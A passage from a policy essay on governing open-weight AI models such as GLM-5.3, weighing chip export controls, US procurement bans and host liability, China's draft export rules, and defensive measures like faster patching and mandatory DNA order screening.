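Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Hardware is a plausible chokepoint because GLM-5.3 needs about ten accelerators to run as published, and repeating its training would take more. Limits on chip exports could slow a foreign group that wanted to retrain a public model, but they would also slow universities and hospitals in the same country.

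Chip controls have had mixed results so far. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States, which he thought put it two years behind. The controls may have delayed Chinese developers without preventing them from publishing dangerous models. An attacker who only wants to run a compressed copy of a model can do so on a few rented chips.

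The department could also stop American companies from running or adapting a model for foreign military-intelligence agencies, since it already has controls on such users. This might inconvenience a state that relied on American cloud services, but it would not affect a state with its own data centres or a ransomware gang that rented machines under a false name.

### Bans on contractors and liability for hosts

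In November, the Republican chairs of the two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap and spread before the government acted. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment, and the chairs want to avoid paying for a similar removal of AI models.

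The concern about dependence is reasonable, and a procurement ban could protect the contractors themselves. If a model has a hidden flaw or behaves unpredictably, keeping it out of a power station reduces the chance of an accident there. But a ban does almost nothing about misuse, because attackers like whoever broke into the South Korean banks don't need a federal contract.

The ban would also apply to models based on their country of origin rather than how dangerous they are. It would cover a small Qwen model that summarises customer complaints, but not an American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. A contractor whose closed model refused to help during a break-in could no longer use GLM-5.2 instead, as Hugging Face did. If Congress adopts the ban, an exception for emergency defence would at least prevent this last problem.

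The committees' report also makes recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Keeping an inventory of models would help whichever country a model came from. A contractor that knew which models its products contained could act on a warning within hours and start planning a replacement before anyone ordered one.

The Trump administration has reportedly considered a broader step, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other technology companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Some of them have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft sells hosting.

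Their warning may still be right, even though they have an interest in it. Liability could reduce casual misuse through American hosts, but customers could move to foreign hosts or private machines, where American investigators would see less. Making hosts liable only when they ignore a specific warning would avoid some of this. A host would have a reason to filter attacks but could still serve an airline that uses the same model for bookings.

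*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes AI journalist Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article counters that safety reviews cannot be enforced unless governments can restrict models that fail them. Peng is nearly right about skilled attackers once the weights are public. He overstates his case about everyone else, because some people misuse whatever is convenient and a ban makes a model less convenient. The article's argument is much stronger for reviews that finish before a model's weights are released.

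### China's draft controls

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and China can stop them from publishing a model. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

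Because of the exemption, the draft would do nothing about a public model whose rating had risen. This is realistic, since an export licence cannot recall files that are already public. Licensing could still affect an unpublished successor, because officials could cite the new rating to refuse or delay its licence. How much officials would examine under the simplified procedure therefore matters more than how many technologies are on the list.

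Chinese scholars have suggested firmer rules. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University to require only a regulatory filing for basic open-source technology and a security assessment for frontier technology, and to keep core national-security technology closed in principle. Huang Li would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities. Read strictly, the vulnerability criterion would already cover GLM-5.3 and many ordinary programming models.

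Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects Beijing to curb releases only when risks it can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Chinese officials may also think they can wait. If Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones, Americans should encounter new dangers first, and China could then block its own upcoming releases. That reasoning fails for dangers that take longer than six months to become obvious, such as those that appear only after attackers have combined a public model with new tools, as the bank burglar did.

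### Protecting the targets

Patches, network defences and checks on DNA orders work against every copy of a model, including private ones, and against attackers who use no AI. Although these measures are slow, they are the only responses here that become more valuable when a model's rating rises, because they work without anyone having to find the attacker first.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a useful precedent because it relied on a dangerous tool that nobody could take back. The attackers' ransomware used a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. Microsoft had published a fix 59 days before the attack, but WannaCry still disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England because many organisations had not installed the fix or were running systems too old to receive it automatically.

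Organisations have not become much faster since. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, during the year, owners fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit in internet-facing devices such as firewalls. The median time to fix them was 32 days. Z.ai took 62 days to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. At that pace, a large share of known flaws would still be unfixed when the next model arrived.

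The flaws that AI models find may take particularly long to eliminate. Those that Z.ai and its partners reported had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Code that old often runs in equipment that is rarely updated. Its owners may need to isolate the equipment from the internet or replace it, which costs more than installing a patch but also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

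AI can shorten the early stages of this work. When a model's risk rating rises, defenders who already have the weights can use the newly discovered capability to find weaknesses in their own systems. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues on similar grounds that governments should preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely.

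Attackers are also already using open tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Webster makes the fair point that attackers also need skill, computing power and motivation, and asks how many groups have all three and lack only a better model. Nobody has a good count, so both sides of the argument rely more on anecdotes than on measurements.

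If a government leaves a model in circulation after its hacking risk has been rated higher, it should pay someone to use the model to defend hospitals, small towns and water companies, because small organisations often lack the staff to do this themselves.

For biological risks, the best-placed defence is screening DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA, so the company making them can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff can check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before shipping anything. This works whether the customer got the idea from GLM-5.3, a closed model or a textbook.

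Screening can also improve without any change to the models. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After companies updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. It still missed about 3%, which is a reason to keep checking customers as well as sequences.

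Laws can hinder this cooperation. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules intended to stop bioweapons from spreading may be increasing the risk. If such a rule prevented a tester from telling a foreign developer or DNA company exactly what a model could do, an exception for vetted biosecurity work would help.

Tse and colleagues give mandatory DNA sequence checks as an example of societal resilience. The checks need to be mandatory because a customer refused by one company can try another, and a single supplier that does not screen orders can defeat the checks at the rest. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so the machines need built-in checks too. Governments can require both kinds of check now, before a test reveals that a model already on thousands of computers is much better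 at biology than its developer thought.
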